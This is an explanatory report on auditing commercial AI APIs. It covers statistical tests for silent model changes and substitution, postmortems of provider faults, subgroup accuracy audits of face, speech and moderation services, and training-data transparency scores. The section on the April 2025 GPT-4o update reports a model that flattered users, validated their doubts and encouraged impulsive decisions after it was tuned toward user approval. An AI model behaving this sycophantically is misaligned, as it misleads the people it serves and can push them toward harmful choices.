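A dollar per test is affordable for a one-off check, but hourly monitoring of hundreds of endpoints becomes expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) cut the cost by requesting only one token and using the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. Some services return the logarithm of the probability for each of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a log probability of −0.69, and 0.1 to −2.30.

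Rounding makes these numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat this N times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value in that list.
3. For each token i, calculate its average log probability in the first period, aᵢ, and in the second, bᵢ.
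4. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
5. Mix the replies from both periods, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Do this many times. The share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

For example, suppose the average for one token moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and the average for another moves from −1.20 to −1.10. S is then (0.12 + 0.10)/2, or 0.11. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce a value that large, the p-value is 0.003 and chance is unlikely to explain the change.

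The one-letter prompt "x" can reveal a change in, say, how a model answers medical questions, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter parameters throughout the model, which slightly shifts its output for almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Their method gave a changed model a higher S than an unchanged one about 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for model equality testing on the same task. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

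The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They replaced the p-value with a stricter rule, comparing each day's replies with the previous day's and reporting a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7, so the rule ignores small shifts.

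| Provider or host | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these were each counted twice because they appeared on both the free and paid endpoints of the same model, so there were probably 35 separate suspected changes.

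Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, partly because they made up most of the sample. Fireworks, Lambda, Nebius and Chutes, which mainly host such models, had 139 of the 189 endpoints. But OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes, when about six would be expected at the average rate for the whole sample. Publishing a model's parameters makes a hosted copy easier to check, but the host is still free to change that copy.

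### What a detected change can mean

The method responds to anything that affects a model's output. A host may have fine-tuned or quantized the model. It may also have moved the same model to different chips or updated the software that runs it, which changes how the computer rounds its calculations. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate these causes. They asked four of the companies about changes they had detected early on. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

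Some changes hardly matter to users. On one endpoint at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts token numbers into characters. Even a real shift in probabilities may leave most answers unchanged. If the probability of the most likely next word falls from 95 to 93 percent, a developer who always takes the most likely word will still get the same one.

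But a small shift can break an application that depends on borderline decisions, such as a filter that rejects any comment the model rates above a fixed score. Only the developer knows where those borderline decisions are. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, accepts that providers will make small changes but asks them to disclose each one so that customers can check their own uses.

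Log probability tracking also requires a service to return log probabilities, and only 164 of the 710 endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter did so. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check there more expensive. Rosa could not use this method on her photo descriptions because OpenAI tells developers not to request log probabilities from GPT-6 Astra.

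### Tests that need only the text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to monitor endpoints that return only text. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a few prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in rounding determine which one the model chooses.

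A tie between two tokens' scores is useful because the slightest change to the model will usually break it. If the scores differ by d, the model chooses the higher-scoring token with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where T is the temperature. When d is zero, the probability is 50 percent at any temperature. If an update raises d to 0.05, the probability rises to only 51 percent at T = 1, which would normally go unnoticed, but to more than 99 percent at T = 0.01.

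The team looked for border inputs by sending each endpoint up to a few thousand one-token prompts, three times each, and keeping those that got more than one answer. They found at least one on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. To monitor an endpoint, they recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later collected three new answers to each. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three new answers will all match a quarter of the time, so relying on one prompt would cause many false alarms. This would happen on all five prompts at once in only about one in a thousand checks.

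The team tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. The change log of Together AI, one of the hosts, confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a newer model twice the size. It announced this publicly, but an application whose developer had missed the announcement would have switched models without receiving an error.

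These endpoints were all cheap. The method also has trouble with models that reason before they answer, because if the service hides the reasoning, the tester never sees the first token. The team could not find a way to run the test on two such endpoints on Amazon Bedrock.

A tester can check whether an endpoint serves the right open-weight model by comparing its outputs with those of a local copy. Comparing the endpoint with its own past outputs cannot show whether the model was right to begin with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a local-copy test designed to work even if the provider is trying to cheat. The tester sends ordinary users' questions, each only once, because a provider that recognised test prompts could send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

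For each question, the test generates 100 answers on the local copy and uses that copy to score every answer, including the endpoint's, by how unlikely its words are. It then ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks will spread evenly over many questions. If they bunch together, the models differ. The test found clear differences in a small Llama model hosted by Nebius and by Novita, but it could hardly detect 8-bit quantization of two other models. Model equality testing could hardly detect it either.

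The same study gives an example of a false alarm. Model equality testing rejected a copy of Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in 19 percent. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, model equality testing rejected the copy in only 21 percent of trials.

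A larger disagreement is about what an honest host may change. In *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that hosts choose their own temperatures, add penalties for repeated words and insert default system prompts, usually without documenting these choices. Under a strict test, all of these changes look like a different model. API-TAIL tries to allow for them and detect only substitution, where a host answers some requests with a cheaper model.

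The test scores how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the advertised model, then adjusts for one temperature across the whole batch. This adjustment removes most of the effect of an unusual setting, which tends to shift all the scores together. Answers from another model should still stand out individually. The test counts the answers whose scores remain more than three standard deviations above normal, and flags the endpoint if that count is higher than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce. In most of the company's experiments, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

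API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent across 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest. When a host replaced 10 percent of answers, API-TAIL detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An older release of the advertised model was the hardest substitute to detect, and the detection rate was zero for one deployment of that release with long answers.

The test needed the allowance for penalties, because without it the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of trials. With the allowance, adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based test detected none of the 10 percent substitutions on short answers. TokenRhythm set the conditions for this comparison, and the other tests were designed to answer a stricter question, so the result does not show that they fail at their intended task.

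| Method | What the tester needs | What an honest endpoint may do |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Several answers per prompt, and the original model or earlier answers | Run the original at full or 16-bit precision |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities from the endpoint | Vary from one request to the next, if the averages hold |
| Border inputs | Text produced at the lowest temperature | Keep choosing between the same tied tokens |
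| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | Use the same model with the same settings |
| API-TAIL | A local copy of the model | Also use its own temperature, penalties and default prompt |

A developer who wants to detect any change in a model needs a strict test, which will sometimes flag harmless changes. A developer who suspects a host of selling a cheaper model under a better model's name needs a test that ordinary settings don't affect. Both also need to check the model on their own task. If a test flagged a change in the model that describes Rosa's photos, she would next send it a fixed set of pictures and see whether the descriptions still mention the dog.

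### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Outside tests rarely reveal the causes of failures, but providers have explained a few. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

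Users noticed the change first. In its initial report, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, which includes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that flatter them, so a measure of approval would tend to reward flattery, which helps explain how the update was released despite this fault. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it needs to test a model's personality as seriously as any other safety risk.

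OpenAI described this as a change to ChatGPT, which used a custom version of GPT-4o. Willison (2025) notes that this version had received five major updates since its launch. Developers who had pinned a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API should not have received the April update, but any who tested prompts in ChatGPT that weekend were using a different model from the one their applications would call.

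### Three faults in Claude's servers

Between early August and early September 2025, three separate errors in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, including answers to API customers. Pinning a snapshot would not have helped, because the errors were in the systems that ran the models.

| Fault | Models affected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers with the wrong configuration | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
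| A faulty setting produced unlikely tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| A software change exposed a hidden compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Almost two weeks from late August |

The routing fault affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to a status notice that Willison (2025) quoted at the time. It worsened from 29 August and affected 16 percent of those requests in the worst hour, on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). The faulty setting could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or an obvious syntax error into a program. The faulty setting and the compiler bug did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

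Users again gave the first warnings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that complaints began in early August but were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

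Ordinary tests can miss a fault like this because the drop in score may be smaller than the margin of error. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of 1,000 test questions right, and a fault reaches 1 percent of requests and spoils half of the correct answers among them. The score falls by 0.4 points, while the margin of error is about 2.5 points. In the hour when the fault reached 16 percent of requests, the score would fall by 6.4 points, but only a test run in that hour, through the same routing, would record it. A narrower check can do better, such as looking for Thai characters in English answers. They should almost never appear there, so even a few cases are a clear sign of a fault. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process after the fault.

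Outside monitoring would have had similar difficulty detecting the routing fault in its early stage. If 1 percent of requests go to the wrong server, a day of hourly checks has only about a 21 percent chance of including a misrouted request.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes had reached different groups of users at different times, so users reported very different symptoms. One change was meant to make old sessions resume faster by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Willison (2026) recounts that a bug caused the reasoning to be deleted at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

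The models had not changed. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the API was unaffected and that it had fixed all three problems by 20 April. But the faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build their own agents. A developer who used the toolkit could therefore have shipped a worse product, even though calling the same model directly through the API would have avoided these problems.

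## Outside audits that found undocumented failures

Repeated tests show when a service changes, but they can miss a failure that has been there since launch. Finding one requires comparing the service's answers with the correct ones separately for each kind of input, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Outside researchers have done this for face analysis, speech recognition and content moderation. They found large gaps in accuracy between groups of people, and the documentation they checked had given developers little or no warning.

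### How a subgroup audit works

Suppose Rosa wants to know whether her feature for finding friends works equally well for all her users. She could run a small audit:

1. Choose the task, the groups to compare and what counts as an error.
2. Collect enough test photos from each group, and establish the right answers without using the service.
3. Send all the photos within a few days, and record the date, the settings and any version number.
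4. Calculate each group's error rate and compare them.

If the service gets shares p₁ and p₂ of the two groups wrong, and the groups have n₁ and n₂ photos, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 200 photos from each group and error rates of 10 and 4 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points and the margin of error is about 5. The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. If Rosa had only 20 photos from the first group, the margin of error would be about 13 points and she could conclude very little. Auditors therefore build balanced test sets, with far more people from small groups than a random sample would contain.

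### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photos contained few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4 percent of the people in one collection released by the US government. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They tested the services in April and May 2017.

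| Error rate (percent) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines these rates as the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. The other numbers in its table fit only if they are the share of each group that the service misclassified, which is how the text discusses them.)

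The mix of people in a test set can greatly change the overall error rate. In the US government's collection, 59.4 percent of the people were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its service would have got only about 5 percent of that collection wrong, compared with 12.1 percent of the audit's test set.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, since the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. In that set, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Photo quality therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Skin colour may not explain it either, because darker skin may correlate with facial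 shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which the researchers could not inspect.

Two of the services did even worse on women with the darkest of the six skin types. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, their error rates were 46.5 and 46.8 percent, which is close to guessing.

Buolamwini and Gebru found no description of the training data and no results on existing gender benchmarks in the providers' documentation. Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, but no provider disclosed that errors fell mostly on one group.

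### How the companies responded

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before the press reported them. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face recognition company.

| Service | Error on darker women, 2017 (percent) | Error on darker women, 2018 (percent) | Gap between best and worst group, 2018 (points) |
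|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | 31.4 |

The three companies' overall error rates also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they did not have to make the service worse for one group to improve it for another.

Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions, which suggests that the audit contributed to the improvements. The companies it named also did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it left out, but this comparison is weaker evidence. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their services may have been improving too.

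The improvement may be smaller on other photographs, because a company could have rebuilt the test set from the paper and tuned its model to it, even though the researchers had not shared the portraits with the companies. Labelling gender more accurately also doesn't guarantee better results on other tasks. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, many of which wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

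Closing a gap like this can also cause harm. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that a well-meant audit can hurt the people it is supposed to protect, especially when it involves sensitive data such as faces. IBM responded to the criticism by building a more varied collection of faces from photos on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, but the site's users had never agreed to that use.

The documentation has changed less than the products. IBM closed its face service in 2020, so developers no longer need a warning about it. In its transparency note for image analysis, Microsoft now advises against classifying gender but gives no error rates by group.

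### Amazon's objection and the reply

Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud division, disputed the follow-up in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he raised four points:

- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches one face to another. Amazon uses different technology and training data for the two.
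- They had not reported a confidence threshold. Amazon recommends 99 percent when police use facial recognition.
- They had used a version of Rekognition that Amazon replaced in November 2018.
- Amazon's own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 photos from six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender labels.

The point about tasks is correct, since an error rate for gender labels does not show how often Rekognition would match an innocent person to a police photo. But it does not excuse the errors in the gender labels, which Amazon also sold.

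A confidence threshold can greatly change a reported error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the Gender Shades test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99 percent, whereas the outside researchers counted every answer. Both figures can be right, but IBM's excludes the women for whom the service was less confident. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women. An application that used such a threshold might mislabel fewer of them but fail to label more.

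The 99 percent recommendation also concerned a different use. Wood wrote that customers mostly use facial analysis to search photo collections, where they often accept lower confidence to get more results. For that purpose, counting every answer is closer to normal practice than applying a 99 percent cut-off.

Amazon's test included 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each ethnic group, enough to reveal a gap of 30 points. The November update may have fixed the problem, or Amazon may have used easier photos, a higher threshold or ethnic groups that each contained a range of skin types. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because Amazon published neither the photos nor the error rates.

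Twenty-six researchers answered Amazon in an open letter. They included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported that the letter accused Wood and a colleague of having "misrepresented the technical details for the work". In a passage quoted by Make Tech Easier, the researchers responded to the point about the difference between the tasks by saying that bias in one system is a reason to worry about another, above all in policing. Their argument is a good reason to test facial recognition, but it is not a substitute for testing it.

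Buolamwini (2019) argued before the US House of Representatives in May 2019 that facial analysis can do harm without identifying anyone. For example, police could use it to search video for people with a particular skin colour. Accurate labels would make such searches more effective, so a low error rate alone does not make a service safe.

### Speech recognition

Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, applied the same design to speech services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 19.8 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities, and matched the recordings by age and gender. The measure was the word error rate:

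word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "he was going to the store" and the transcript reads "he going to the door", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33 percent.

The average error rate across the five services was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, and all five did worse on Black speakers. The averages don't show how many transcripts would be useless in practice. More than a fifth of the excerpts from Black speakers had an error rate of at least 50 percent, compared with fewer than 2 percent of those from white speakers.

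The researchers could partly investigate the cause without seeing inside the services. They compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers and found that the gap was just as large. Vocabulary and grammar could not explain the gap in these phrases, so they attributed it to the part of the system that turns sound into words. However, the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so regional accents may account for some of the difference.

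Koenecke and colleagues urged companies to measure such gaps regularly and publish the results. Amazon has since released a service card for its transcription service that includes accuracy by speaker group. The 2020 figures are now out of date for all of these services, but Google's results on spoken digits showed that a newer model doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap. Audits since 2025 have examined other groups of speakers. They include the studies of people with motor speech disorders and of children's voices described earlier.

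### Content moderation

Websites use moderation services to score comments for hate speech and other abuse. These services can flag harmless comments or miss hateful ones. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in five services, sending more than five million requests between March and August 2024. They ran the main tests twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

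The table compares two of the four test sets. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments by real people, and the abuse in it is mostly open. ToxiGen is largely machine-written and contains implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or open insults. Half the texts in each set are harmless.

| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Civil Comments (percent) | Hateful texts missed, Civil Comments (percent) | Harmless texts flagged, ToxiGen (percent) | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen (percent) |
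|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 | 1.8 | 39.1 | 35.5 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 | 63.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 | 25.6 | 5.6 | 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 20.9 | 1.2 | 75.4 |

(OpenAI's last figure conflicts with its published accuracy of 70.3 percent on ToxiGen, which would mean that it missed about 54 percent.)

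Results for some groups were far worse. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. A website that deleted everything the service flagged would have removed nearly all of these texts.

These figures depend on human judgments about what is hateful, and people disagree. When the researchers reread a sample of the texts that the services had supposedly missed, they judged 7 to 12 percent not hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 12 to 18 percent.

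A second experiment avoided most of this problem by changing only the group named in a sentence. If a service gives "Being gay is great" a higher score for hate than "Being straight is great", the difference must come from the word "gay", whatever anyone thinks of the sentence. The measure is

difference = score with the majority group − score with the minority group

A negative result means that the minority term raises the score. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, a difference of −0.06. For the word "gay", the average difference across the test sentences was −0.24. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score, which could help explain why the services missed a lot of abuse aimed at that group.

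Developers would have found little of this in the documentation. Hartmann and colleagues compared what the five providers published and found that only Perspective's documentation covered the origin of its training data, its ethical risks and how to choose a threshold. Google told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." Developers could not learn from this warning that neutral comments about Jewish or disabled people are especially likely to be flagged.

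Even Perspective's figures, though correct for text like its makers' own test data, were a poor guide to other kinds of text. Its model cards reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUC is the chance that the service scores a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Perspective's makers had published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

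As with Rekognition, these results depend on the choice of threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more but also raised more false alarms. To make that adjustment, a developer needs to know that the usual threshold fails on implicit hate speech and to have examples for testing a new one.

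Two of the five services have changed since the audit. OpenAI introduced a new moderation model in September 2024, a month after the last experiment, and Perspective has shut down. Anyone using OpenAI's service today would need to repeat the tests to find out whether the figures above still apply to the new model.

### What zero failures can establish

An audit that finds no failures also provides evidence, but less than it may seem to. Suppose Rosa sends a service 300 photos of dogs and it recognises every one. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

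(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

Rosa can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. When none of n tests fail, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, so she would need about 3,000 photos without a failure to lower it to 0.1 percent. A rate of 1 percent may still be too high, because an app that handles 100,000 dog photos a day would miss 1,000 of them.

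In Gender Shades, Microsoft's service made no errors on about 385 lighter-skinned men, which by the same calculation is consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.8 percent.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one dog are closer to a single test, since whatever makes the first frame easy makes the rest easy too. The bound also applies only to photos like those in the sample. If 10 of Rosa's 300 photos were taken at night and the service got all 10 right, its failure rate on night photos could still be as high as 26 percent. The test provides no bound for kinds of photo she left out, or for the model that replaces this one next month.

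Companies sometimes use evidence from one group of users to reassure another. Buolamwini described a landlord in Brooklyn who wanted to install a face recognition lock in a building where more than 90 percent of the tenants were people of colour. The manufacturer reassured the tenants that 40 percent of Fortune 100 companies used its technology. Even if the locks had worked perfectly at those companies, they might not work as well for the tenants, because the office workers may look quite different and may use the locks under different conditions.

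Audits with modest samples have been much better at exposing failures than at certifying that a service is safe, because a failure is easier to interpret than a success. One misread photo proves that the service can misread such a photo, and a few dozen can show that the problem is common.

### What black-box access cannot reveal

All these audits relied on black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that such access is too limited for a thorough audit. They distinguish it from white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect and modify the model itself, and from what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, internal test results and other records of how the company built the system.

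Rare failures are hard to find by random testing. If one input in a million triggers a failure, 300 random tests have a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. Five million tests would almost certainly find it, but Perspective accepted one request a second by default, so running them would have taken 58 days. An auditor with white-box access can instead calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a mistake, and search in that direction.

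The causes of failures are also difficult to establish from outside. Hartmann and colleagues tried to identify the words behind each wrong decision by hiding parts of a sentence and checking how the score changed. For Perspective and Microsoft's service, this took two weeks of continuous requests. The tests showed that terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" often pushed harmless sentences over the threshold. The researchers suspect that the training data contained these words mainly in hateful sentences, but they would need the data to confirm it. A service may also combine several models and filters, which outsiders cannot test separately because they see only the final answer.

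*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, mainly because this lets auditors test how the system actually behaves, whatever is inside it. Even a complete description of the training data could not have given the error rate for darker-skinned women; auditors had to submit photographs to measure it.

Past public audits support this defence for failures that are common and easy to describe. Buolamwini and Gebru never saw the companies' code, yet Microsoft and Face++ cut their worst error rates to below 5 percent within a year of hearing about them. The companies already had the access needed to find the cause, but they had lacked the measurement or a reason to act on it. Outside pressure helps much less with a failure that no auditor thinks to test for. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask providers to disclose, for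 example, whether they trained a model only on explicit hate speech, so that developers know to test it on implicit hate speech.

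## Training data: what is disclosed, what can be inferred and what it predicts

A description of the training data could help developers decide what to test, as Hartmann and colleagues argue, but most providers of large models publish little about their data. Researchers with access to training data have found that models tend to do better on things that appear in it often. With a description of the data, a developer could use this finding to choose her tests, but it would not give her an error rate.

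### What provenance would tell a developer

Training-data provenance covers where the data came from, how someone selected and labelled it, and under what rights the provider used it. For Rosa, each part has a practical use:

- If most of the pictures came from professional photo agencies, she should test blurred phone photos taken at night.
- If nearly all the captions were in English, she should check any descriptions she requests in Spanish.
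- If the provider had no clear right to use the pictures, she may want to ask who bears the cost of a legal claim.
- If the data included a public test, the model's score on that test may be too high.

The name of a source does not fully describe the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) gives the example of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model developer that names it has not disclosed which pages it kept or how it changed them. The paper also cites a 2021 study of C4, a filtered collection of web text, which found that the filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities. A developer who knew only that the text came from the web would not expect this text to be missing.

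### What thirteen companies disclosed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publish about their flagship foundation models, the large models that other people build applications on. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

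The mean was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The two groups of indicators that concern the data most directly are data acquisition and data properties. The 12 data acquisition indicators cover topics such as the main public, licensed and machine-generated sources. The five data properties indicators cover size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and whether the description would let someone rebuild the dataset.

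| Company | Total score | Data acquisition (percent) | Data properties (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Writer | 72 | 58 | 40 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 33 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 17 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17 | 20 |
| Meta | 31 | 33 | 20 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17 | 20 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
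| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Companies scored an average of 31 percent on data acquisition and 15 percent on data properties, and eight scored zero on data properties. AI21 Labs disclosed almost everything about how it obtained its data, but not the dataset's size or languages.

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the Index's history. IBM was the only company to name its licensed data sources. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), it was also the only one to describe its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and to give outside parties such as auditors access to it. IBM sells mainly to businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs. Its result shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but a company facing more copyright lawsuits might find it harder.

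The scores also depend on how much effort a company put into the exercise. The seven companies that prepared their own reports scored, on average, about twice as high as the six whose reports the Index team compiled from public documents. A company that writes its own report can add information it has never published.

Rosa can use only part of this. Amazon's score is for Nova Premier, a language model, and does not cover Rekognition. Microsoft and Cohere declined to take part. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, since the 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues is the journal version of the same index, not a new round of scores.

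### Why the average fell by 17 points

Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies the Index covered. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered 14 developers, and nine of them were also in the 2025 edition. Comparing those nine across the two editions separates the effect of this change from other causes of the fall.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 58 |
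| The nine repeat companies in 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine companies in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

About 3 points of the fall came from losing five developers that had scored above average. Another 8 or 9 points came from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. These changes account for about two thirds of the fall. The companies included in the Index in both years scored 5 to 6 points lower in the second.

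Even that smaller fall was uneven. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The other seven gained about 2 points on average, because large rises at IBM and Writer outweighed falls at the remaining five.

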